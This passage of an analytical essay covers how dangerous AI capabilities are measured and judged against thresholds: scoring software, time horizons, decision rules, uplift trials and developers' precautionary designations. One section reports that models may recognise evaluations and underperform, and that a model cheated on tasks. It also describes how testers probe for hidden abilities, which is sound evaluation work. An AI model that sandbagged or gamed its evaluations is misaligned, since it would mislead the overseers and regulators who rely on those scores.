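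The two scores came from different reasoning settings, but the software still accounted for most of the difference. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard software and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. A tester who used only the Standard software would conclude that reasoning effort matters a great deal, since the score rose from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, while one who used only the adapter would find that it hardly matters. Because the effect of reasoning effort depends on the software, testers can't correct for the two separately.

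OpenAI had already complained about the Standard software in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's claim that these features matter. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer could instead benefit from a low score, and would then have little reason to look for settings that raise it.

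Readers can easily miss such differences. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with an earlier 7.8% for Sol. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard software, so the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

The required success rate can reverse the order of two models. Metavert lists METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At a 50% success rate, Opus has a time horizon of about 12 hours and Gemini about 6.4 hours. At 80%, Opus has about 70 minutes and Gemini about 90. Only Opus would cross a threshold of eight hours at 50%, and only Gemini would cross one of 80 minutes at 80%. The intervals around the 80% figures overlap so much that this reversal may be noise. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is not noise, since across six recent models the 80% horizon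 is roughly a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50% one.

Neither rate suits every threat. An attacker who gets caught after one failure needs a reliable model, but one who can retry freely may need only one success in five. On METR's curve, the 20% horizon is longer than the 50% horizon by the same factor that the 80% horizon is shorter. For Opus 4.6 that factor is about ten, which puts the 20% horizon at roughly 120 hours. That figure is not a reliable estimate, because it extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR has.

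### Defining the quantity by its procedure

Metrologists call quantities like these method-defined measurands, because their values exist only relative to a prescribed procedure. One example is the octane number of petrol, which indicates how well the fuel resists knocking in an engine. Laboratories measure it by running the petrol in a standard test engine and comparing it with reference fuels. The engine runs at 600 revolutions per minute in the Research method and at 900, with a hotter intake, in the Motor method. Ordinary European petrol scores about 95 by the Research method and about 85 by the Motor method. Neither figure is the "true" octane number, but laboratories that follow the same method can expect to agree closely.

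On this view, Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% do not conflict, just as 85 and 95 do not. ARC Prize takes a similar view. It uses the Standard software to compare models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A developer could similarly write a capability threshold by naming the tasks, the agent software, the budget, the number of attempts and the rule for handling cheating. Two laboratories would then no longer differ on most of the choices in the first table.

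A prescribed test procedure works for petrol partly because engineers can check the ratings against knocking in real engines. Evaluators have no such check against real catastrophes, so prescribing a procedure for testing models can make the scores reproducible without making them a good guide to danger.

Testing every model in the same way also suits some models better than others. NAAIMES says that testers should always score outputs in the same way, but it is more flexible about how they obtain them. If a prompt works badly for a model, testers learn little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

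A protocol could fix the effort instead of the set-up. For example, each team might get 200 hours of staff time and a fixed computing budget, and use any methods it liked. The score would then partly reflect the team's skill, so two laboratories would agree less often. But if several teams tried, a regulator could take the highest score. This makes sense for a dangerous capability, because a genuine success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the team tested it poorly.

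### Whether independent testers agree

Public bodies have begun to write shared guidance, but none of it yet settles the choices testers must make in a dangerous-capability test. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The NAAIMES guidance, released in July, builds on that draft. It leaves most settings to testers, who should record and justify their choices. It omits uplift studies, red-teaming and the interpretation of results, and covers AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) only in passing, although these areas matter most for biological and cyber thresholds. The network plans to give agents particular attention next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions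 in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

NIST is pursuing two different approaches. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) offers organisations a four-stage method for building assessments to suit their own needs. This may help a hospital choose software, but it won't make two hospitals' results comparable. A programme NIST launched in July is closer to a standard laboratory test, because it tests models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that handle images and text. It therefore provides little evidence so far about dangerous capabilities.

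There is little evidence that independent testers agree. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed NAAIMES, ran a pilot joint test. Their first finding was that small differences in method can have a large impact. The institutes debugged the code together, so testers working separately would probably differ more.

A third joint exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Another part of the exercise compared how safely agents behaved in different languages. Overall, agents passed about 40% of the safety tests in English, slightly more than in other languages. This comparison does not show whether two laboratories would reach the same verdict on one model. So far,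 the joint tests give stronger evidence that the choice of method affects results than that different testers agree.

Some future agreement between testers' and developers' scores may also be weaker evidence than it seems. NAAIMES advises testers to check their early results against the developer's published scores and to investigate substantial discrepancies. This is a good way to catch a faulty set-up, such as a cloud provider running a degraded version of the model. But a tester who keeps adjusting until the scores match has not independently confirmed the developer's results.

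### Attackers and later methods

Attackers do not follow the test protocol, and they can spend more or combine several models. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. A protocol that prescribed a single agent would give reproducible scores but miss most of that ability.

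Better methods also appear after the test. OpenAI published its two settings about a month after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol would have been below a 30% threshold on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in the original software and above it with the new settings, without any change to the model.

Defenders of the measurement view can reply that laboratories often revise their protocols and could do so on a schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. It also recommends periodic reviews, with extra ones after major changes. Under a similar rule, a finding that a model is below a capability threshold could expire after six months, or as soon as someone publishes a method that raises the score by more than a stated amount.

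In January 2026, METR adopted a larger set of tasks and new test software. Its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5 (METR, 2026). GPT-5's estimate went from about 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly three and a half hours, so it would have crossed a three-hour threshold only under the new version of the test. METR labels the versions and keeps the old figures available, so readers can tell a change in the test from a change in the models.

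Revising the test keeps the measurement up to date, but someone has to decide whether the threshold should change with it. If reviews follow a schedule, a new method may also go unassessed until the next one. This delay matters less if the developer can still restrict the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can apply the new method to their own copy, and a revised verdict comes too late to prevent that.

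### When a model underperforms

NAAIMES notes that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that it may recognise a test without writing anything that reveals this. The model could then score below its real ability, perhaps because its training had rewarded it for appearing harmless. METR observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show that Sol was holding back, and its cheating, if anything, raised its score.

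The possibility that elicitation missed an ability weakens claims of inability much more than claims of ability. Solving a hard task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model failed under those conditions. To conclude that the model can't do the task, the tester also has to assume that the elicitation would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

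Testers can check that assumption to some extent. They can train the model further on a few similar tasks and see whether its score rises by more than such brief training should produce. They can also train copies of a model to hide an ability they know it has, and ask a second team to find it. If that team found the ability in nine copies out of ten, the testers would have a rough idea of how often their methods miss a hidden ability, though only for the kinds of hiding they had thought to train.

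## Turning an uncertain result into a yes or no

Even after testers have agreed on the tasks, the software and the budget, chance still affects the score. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 50% success rate on a certain kind of intrusion task, and a model solves 17 of the 40 tasks in the test, or 42.5%. A different sample of 40 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a different score. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 28.5% to 57.8%. The model's true success rate could therefore be well below the threshold or somewhat above it, but the developer still has to decide whether the model has crossed it.

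Three simple rules are available:

1. Go by the best estimate. Since 42.5% is below 50%, the model has not crossed.
2. Clear the model only if the whole interval is below 50%. The interval reaches 57.8%, so the developer cannot clear it.
3. Declare a crossing only if the whole interval is above 50%. The interval starts at 28.5%, so there is no crossing to declare.

Given the same score and interval, the developer can release the model without further safeguards under the first and third rules, but has to add safeguards or keep testing under the second.

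Metrologists call such an instruction a decision rule. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the international guide to checking products against limits, defines one as a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. The guide is about items such as ball bearings and water samples. In AI testing, accepting a bad item corresponds to a miss, in which a developer clears a model that has crossed the threshold, and rejecting a good one corresponds to a false alarm. The guide calls the chance of the first error the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk, after the people each error usually harms.

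The guide applies only to fully defined quantities. A success rate on specified tasks can be one, but "meaningful assistance" is not.

### Guard bands

The first rule is called simple acceptance. It is also called shared risk, because both sides accept the consequences of errors near the limit. If a score falls exactly on the limit, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 50%.

A tester can reduce the chance of a miss by adding a guard band, a safety margin between the threshold and the score at which a model is cleared. Laboratories usually express its width in multiples of the expanded uncertainty, U, which is normally twice the standard uncertainty. For a model whose true rate is 50%, the standard uncertainty of a score on 40 tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points, so U is 15.8 points. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global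 association of bodies that accredit laboratories, lists the guard bands in the table below and the risk of each. The last two columns apply them to the invented test.

| Guard band | Stated risk | Highest score that clears a model | Verdict on 17 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 U | Miss: below one in a million | 1 of 40 | Not clear |
| 1.5 U | Miss: below 0.16% | 10 of 40 | Not clear |
| 1 U | Miss: below 2.5% | 13 of 40 | Not clear |
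| 0.83 U | Miss: below 5% | 14 of 40 | Not clear |
| None | Miss: below 50% | 19 of 40 | Clear |
| −1 U | False alarm: below 2.5% | 26 of 40 | Clear |

The risk figures assume normally distributed errors, a poor approximation for the first row. The third row is nearly the same as requiring the whole interval to be below the threshold, and the last row is nearly the same as requiring it to be above.

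Police use a guard band of the last kind for speeding. In OIML's example, the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit, an officer should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. According to the guide, people often use such a rule when they want clear evidence of a breach before taking a negative action. In another of its examples, a resistor factory protects the customer instead by rejecting doubtful resistors. Ten of every 100 resistors it makes are outside the specification. With a guard band, the factory rejects 16 of every 100, including seven good ones, and the faulty share of those it sells falls to about 1%.

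A test result does not determine whether a dangerous model should be treated like the driver or like the resistor. The guide calls the choice of limits a matter for "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences, and leaves it outside its scope. This supports the view that a determination includes a step that requires judgment. It also supports the measurement reading, since factories make this choice once and their inspectors then apply it thousands of times without reconsidering it.

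ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring, because an item can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. The agreement should also cover retesting. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would pass, by solving 13 tasks or fewer, about 2% of the time. If the developer could draw ten fresh sets of tasks and report only the lowest score, the chance of passing would rise to 18%.

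The choice of rule also affects whether a developer wants to run a good test. Under the third rule, a model crosses if it solves at least nine of 10 tasks, 27 of 40 or 220 of 400, so the required score falls from 90% to 55% as the test gets larger. A developer that hopes to avoid a declaration is therefore better off with a small, noisy test. Under the second rule, a model is cleared if it solves at most one of 10 tasks, 13 of 40 or 180 of 400. The highest score that clears it rises from 10% to 45%, so the same developer benefits from a larger test. This seems a good reason for regulators to prefer the second rule whenever developers run their own tests, regardless of which kind of error they consider worse.

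Regulators in other fields limit how much a laboratory's own uncertainty can affect a decision. ILAC reports that the World Anti-Doping Agency sets one guard band for all laboratories, regardless of how precise each one is. Inspectors of measuring instruments may also refuse to rely on a result if its expanded uncertainty exceeds a third of the permitted error.

Laboratories' usual way of settling who chooses the decision rule may not suit AI. ILAC leaves the choice to whoever receives the verdict, on the grounds that the recipient takes the risk of a wrong one. That makes sense for a factory that sends out its gauges for calibration. But when a developer commissions a test of its own model, the developer is the recipient, while much of the harm from a missed dangerous capability falls on people outside the contract.

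### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

If the aim is to keep costs down, OIML notes, a suitable economic model can reduce the choice of rule to direct calculation. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Declaring a crossing costs C(false alarm) if the declaration is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Clearing the model has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Declaring is cheaper when

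p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

To use this rule, the tester needs p, the probability that the true success rate is above 50%, which the 95% interval does not supply. The tester can estimate p by starting with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from zero to 100% as equally likely before the test, and updating it with the 17 successes and 23 failures. This gives a p of about 0.174, so the verdict changes when a miss is (1 − 0.174) / 0.174, or about 4.7, times as bad as a false alarm.

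Someone who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm has a cut-off of 1/4 and should clear the model, while someone who thinks it is ten times as bad has a cut-off of 1/11 and should declare a crossing. Both have the same data and have done the arithmetic correctly, so competent bodies can differ here for reasons each can defend.

The familiar conventions also imply how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, though few people who use them state the ratio. Deciding by whether p is above one half treats the two errors as equally bad. Requiring p to be below 5% before clearing a model treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and requiring 2.5% treats it as 39 times as bad. A developer that says it follows standard statistical practice has adopted one of these ratios, even if nobody there considered it.

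Some of the disagreement over costs is about facts. Suppose a false alarm would cost $50 million in delay, and a missed crossing would have a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected cost of a miss is then $100 million, only twice that of a false alarm, and the developer should clear the model. If the chance of an attack is one in 200, the expected cost is $500 million and the developer should declare a crossing. Two people who agree on how bad the attack would be could still disagree about that chance, with little evidence to settle it.

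The harms from false alarms and missed risks are also hard to separate. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that an overly strict evaluation can restrict a model's benefits, and can also make people trust the evaluation less when a real risk appears later. A false alarm could therefore make a later, correct warning less effective.

The decision also depends on the prior. OIML's guide bases it on a factory's earlier output, but a developer has only a few earlier models, which differ from the new one. Suppose two analysts replace the uniform prior with earlier evidence worth ten tasks, with six solved in the first analyst's evidence and four in the second's. The first gets p = 0.28 and the second 0.13. If both think a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the first declares a crossing and the second doesn't.

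A larger test would make most of these differences irrelevant. If the model had solved 170 of 400 tasks, still 42.5%, the interval would run from 37.7% to 47.4% and p would be about 0.0014. A miss would then have to be about 700 times as bad as a false alarm to justify declaring a crossing, so almost everyone would reach the same verdict. This holds only if the extra tasks are new ones of the same kind. Running the same 40 tasks ten times would show how consistent the model is on those tasks, but little about how it would do on others.

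The formula has a weakness because it treats every miss as equally harmful. A model with a true rate of 51% is hardly more dangerous than one at 49%. With a result of 17 of 40, the probability that the true rate is above 60% is only about 1%, so if the model is above the threshold, it is probably only slightly above. An analyst who treated larger misses as more harmful would be more willing to clear the model than the 4.7 suggests. This weakness matters less where danger rises in jumps, for example if attackers would only start using a model once it could finish a whole attack.

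### "Cannot rule out"

Under the second rule, a developer often can't say whether a model has crossed the threshold. ILAC gives laboratories terms for such results. With a guard band of U on each side, a score of 13 or fewer in the invented test is a pass, 14 to 19 a conditional pass, 21 to 26 a conditional fail and 27 or more a fail. A developer could attach different duties to each verdict, such as interim safeguards while it tests further.

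Developers tend instead to write that they cannot rule out a crossing, and some have then treated the model as if it had crossed. Taken literally, the phrase is almost uninformative, because no finite test can rule out anything completely. It becomes informative once someone states how low the probability of a crossing must be to count as ruled out. With a result of 17 out of 40, a tester can rule out a crossing if that probability must be below 20%, but not if it must be below 5%.

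A developer can say it couldn't rule out a crossing either because a crossing is probable or because it tested too little. If a model fails both tasks in a two-task test, a uniform prior gives a 12.5% probability that its true success rate is above 50%. That is close to the 17% for the model that solved 17 of 40, although the first developer has learned almost nothing and the second has found a fairly capable model. Readers therefore need to know how thoroughly a developer tested its model to interpret the statement.

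Easy tests make it simpler to rule out a dangerous capability, but only while models still fail them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is likely to be safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Failure is evidence of safety only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. Once models routinely pass the easy tests, such as written biology questions, developers lose their easiest way to rule out a crossing. Unless they build harder tests, they will be unable to rule one out for any new model, whether or not it is dangerous.

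Such a precautionary designation is a decision about what to do. It may have been the right decision on the evidence at the time even if a better test later shows that the model was below the threshold. A second laboratory could check whether the probability was above the 5% standard, but it could not check the choice of 5% in the same way.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version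 of that model finished in six of ten.

The 95% intervals, again by Wilson's method, are 11% to 60% for the earlier version and 31% to 83% for the later one. They overlap so much that the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. However, the later version also finished three of ten attempts at a second network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had never completed, and this suggests that the later version is better.

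Whether either version has crossed a threshold depends on how often a model has to succeed. The probabilities below use the uniform prior.

| What counts as a crossing | Earlier version (3 of 10) | Later version (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one complete attack | Crossed | Crossed |
| True success rate above 50% | Probability 0.11 | Probability 0.73 |
| True success rate above 80% | Probability below 0.001 | Probability 0.05 |

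At the 50% bar, a developer following the cost rule would declare a crossing for the earlier version only if a miss were at least about eight times as bad as a false alarm. The developer would declare a crossing for the later version even if both errors were equally bad.

Companies' written thresholds correspond to different rows. In the wording Jackson and colleagues collected, OpenAI's Critical level refers to what a model "can" do, which one success might satisfy. One of Meta's enabling capabilities is that a model "reliably" completes complex hacking exercises. Magic's policy refers to "a substantial chance" that an undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing power breaks critical infrastructure.

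As with time horizons, the right threshold depends on whether an attacker can retry. One success seems enough for a criminal gang with a list of poorly defended companies. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the gang has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A spy who wants to enter one well-guarded network needs a more reliable model, and the simulation can't show how reliable a model would be on such a network. AISI explains that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

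A rule based on one success also has to fix the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least once in 10% of ten-attempt tests but in 63% of hundred-attempt tests, so a tester who made more attempts would be more likely to declare a crossing for the same model. Failing every attempt doesn't prove much either, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about a third of tests.

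Partial progress gives more information than the number of complete attacks. The earlier Mythos version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores progress through them. Recording where each of ten attempts stopped distinguishes between models better than recording ten failures, which makes milestones useful as an early warning. But an attacker who completes 22 steps has not taken over the network, so a threshold based on average steps would need its own justification.

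All ten attempts were on the same network. The intervals therefore estimate how often the model would finish that network again, and don't cover the uncertainty about other networks. AISI has tried only one other. AISI cautiously concluded from the first result that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access. It said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

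OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics about Mythos have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. This argument bears more on how much harm a missed crossing would do than on whether a model has crossed. It might justify a somewhat lower estimate of that harm, but a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare disasters.

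### The novice laboratory trial

Biology offers a more direct test, because researchers can measure how much a model helps people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each participant was in.

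The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant effect, but so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they observed without AI, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

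In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some improvement at 85.5%. The interval includes both 1 (no uplift) and 2 (a doubling). If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AI at least doubles the success rate is about 13%.

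If a regulator's threshold were any uplift, it would therefore declare a crossing unless it thought a false alarm was about six times as bad as a miss. If the threshold were a doubling, it would clear the models unless it thought a miss was about seven times as bad as a false alarm. If the threshold were a rise of 20 percentage points in completion of the core tasks, the trial would be enough to clear the models under any of the usual rules, because the difference between the groups was −1.4 points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7. The trial can exclude a 20-point rise but not a doubling because the starting rate was only 6.6%, so a doubling would add only about seven points.

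Whether one result was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off also depended on which participants were counted. In cell culture, 69% of all participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it (p = 0.059). Among participants who met the trial's attendance criteria, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). The first comparison is the safer guide to the effect of offering people a model, since those who drop out of the two groups may differ, while the second is closer to what persistent attackers might gain.

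Finer measurements showed a more consistent advantage for participants with AI, who were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. This suggests that models helped people start and make progress even where few finished. A threshold based on complete success would not count that help, although attackers with more than eight weeks might benefit from it.

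The trial is weaker evidence about current models, because it tested those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk. Participants varied greatly in how much they used the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. For a determination today, the trial may be most useful as evidence of how large a trial must be to reach a verdict. With success rates this low, even a trial with 150 people and eight weeks of work can't settle whether AI doubles the success rate.

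### Whether testers can leave the verdict to others

Philosophers have argued about this last step since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner observed that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is the argument from inductive risk. The cost rule expresses it in arithmetic, since nobody can turn 0.17 into a yes or no without some view of how bad each of the two errors would be.

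Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities for others to act on. He also pointed out that the same hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. For example, a hospital choosing software and a government considering restrictions might both want to know how likely a model is to exceed a 50% success rate, but neither would want the tester to adjust the answer for the other's stakes.

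Testing laboratories already work in much this way. Under ILAC's guidelines, when a job needs no verdict, the laboratory reports the value and its uncertainty. When a customer wants a verdict, the laboratory applies a rule that the customer has agreed to. The rule still involves a value judgment, but someone other than the tester has made it in writing before the test. This works well for the 17-of-40 example, where the tester reports the score and the probability of 0.17, and whoever is responsible decides how serious each kind of error is relative to the other.

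Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has also accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is correct. Heather Douglas developed the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists risk error long before the final verdict, when they choose methods and classify their data. Her main case was dioxin research, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist who was unsure about a slide had to decide whether to classify it as cancerous, and a mistake in each direction carried a different danger.

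AI testers also have to classify borderline cases. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR classified cheating. In the invented test, suppose that in three of the 23 failures the model reached its target but crashed the server in the process. If the tester counts these as successes, the score becomes 20 of 40 and the probability of a crossing rises from 0.17 to 0.5. A tester who reports only one of these figures has already made much of the yes-or-no decision.

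One remedy is to report both figures. Gregor Betz defended a version of this in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can avoid inductive risk by hedging their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. Here the tester would report that the probability of a crossing is between 0.17 and 0.5, depending on how one treats the three crashes. A recipient who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm has a cut-off of 0.09, and can decide from the report because the whole range is above that. If the recipient thinks a miss is three times as bad, the cut-off of 0.25 falls inside the range, and the recipient also has to decide how to treat the crashes.

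Hedging therefore works when the whole hedged range falls on one side of the recipient's cut-off, which often doesn't happen in a real evaluation. Ten unsettled yes-or-no choices about grading and analysis produce 1,024 possible results, and a range that covers them all may be too wide to be useful. In practice the tester picks a few to report, partly by judging which errors matter. Hong and colleagues reported their uncertainty thoroughly but still had to choose how to summarize it. They wrote that models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. A reader who remembered only the first half of that summary would judge the danger differently from one who remembered only the second.

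Betz recommends hedges like "cannot rule out" as a way to avoid judging whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the consequences of a claim. Such a hedge can be perfectly safe as a report of evidence, but it stops being neutral if a policy attaches duties to it. A tester who knows that those words will trigger restrictions has to make that judgment before writing them.

Rudner and Douglas seem right that testers can't hand over every choice, but Jeffrey seems right that they can hand over the largest one. A convention could settle many of the remaining choices before the test, such as how to grade a run in which the server crashed. The relative weight of false alarms and misses could be set in advance too, but the people setting it would have to say publicly how many false alarms they would tolerate to avoid one miss. AISI publishes its success rates and writes that they do not show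 when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. Someone else then has to supply the threshold, the required success rate and the weight given to each kind of error, and for most models so far that has been the company that built them.

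## How developers have declared thresholds crossed or not crossed

At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model. Staff first run automated tests, each with an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chose beforehand to signal that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. If every score stays below its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold. If any score reaches its indicative threshold, the group can declare a crossing or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI writes that the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a high score alone does not establish a crossing.

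The group has little independence from OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes all final decisions and can act without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but the experts have no vote.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of twelve developers to document a role like that officer's in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on its tests. If a model reaches one, the company assesses it more closely and may still conclude that it is below the critical capability level.

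### Stronger safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without finding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic had started preparing them before it had a model that needed them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It called the decision a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025). Anthropic later explained that, as its models' test results improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

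The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the evaluations, an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten participants spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

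Groups this small give imprecise results. With nine people per group and a hypothetical standard deviation of 20 points in their scores, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 20 points either way. The trial also ended with a written plan, so even a large difference would not show that anyone could have carried the plan out.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It was OpenAI's first system at that level. Fourteen months later, its biology designation for GPT-6 Astra was still precautionary. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, gives Astra's results on four written tests of laboratory knowledge. The indicative thresholds came from experts' performance on the same questions.

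| Test | Indicative threshold | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating a model. By that count, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but it exceeded only two if refusals count as failures. The difference comes from the multiple-choice test, in which Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined to fully answer another 16. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio excludes refusals in its own tests of Astra. Doing the same here gives 38 of 44, or 86%, which is above the 80% threshold. With all 60 questions counted, Astra would have needed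 to get ten of the 16 right to reach 80%. That seems likely given how well it did on the others, unless it declined the hardest ones.

It isn't obvious how many of the four tests a model should have to pass. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and is considering retiring them. It also says laboratory uplift studies may change the conclusion. So the scores support caution, but they don't establish that Astra could help a novice make a weapon.

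### The first High designation in cyber

OpenAI came closer to a fixed rule in cybersecurity. In November 2025, it described its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable but below the High capability threshold, and expected models to cross that threshold soon. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack and operating consistently. OpenAI matched each of these three skills with a test, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which followed in February 2026, was the first model to exceed all three test thresholds.

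OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. None of them includes a well-defended network with people watching for intruders. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the High threshold but couldn't rule it out, and it applied the High safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this qualification in a post, quoted by Fortune (2026), that called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

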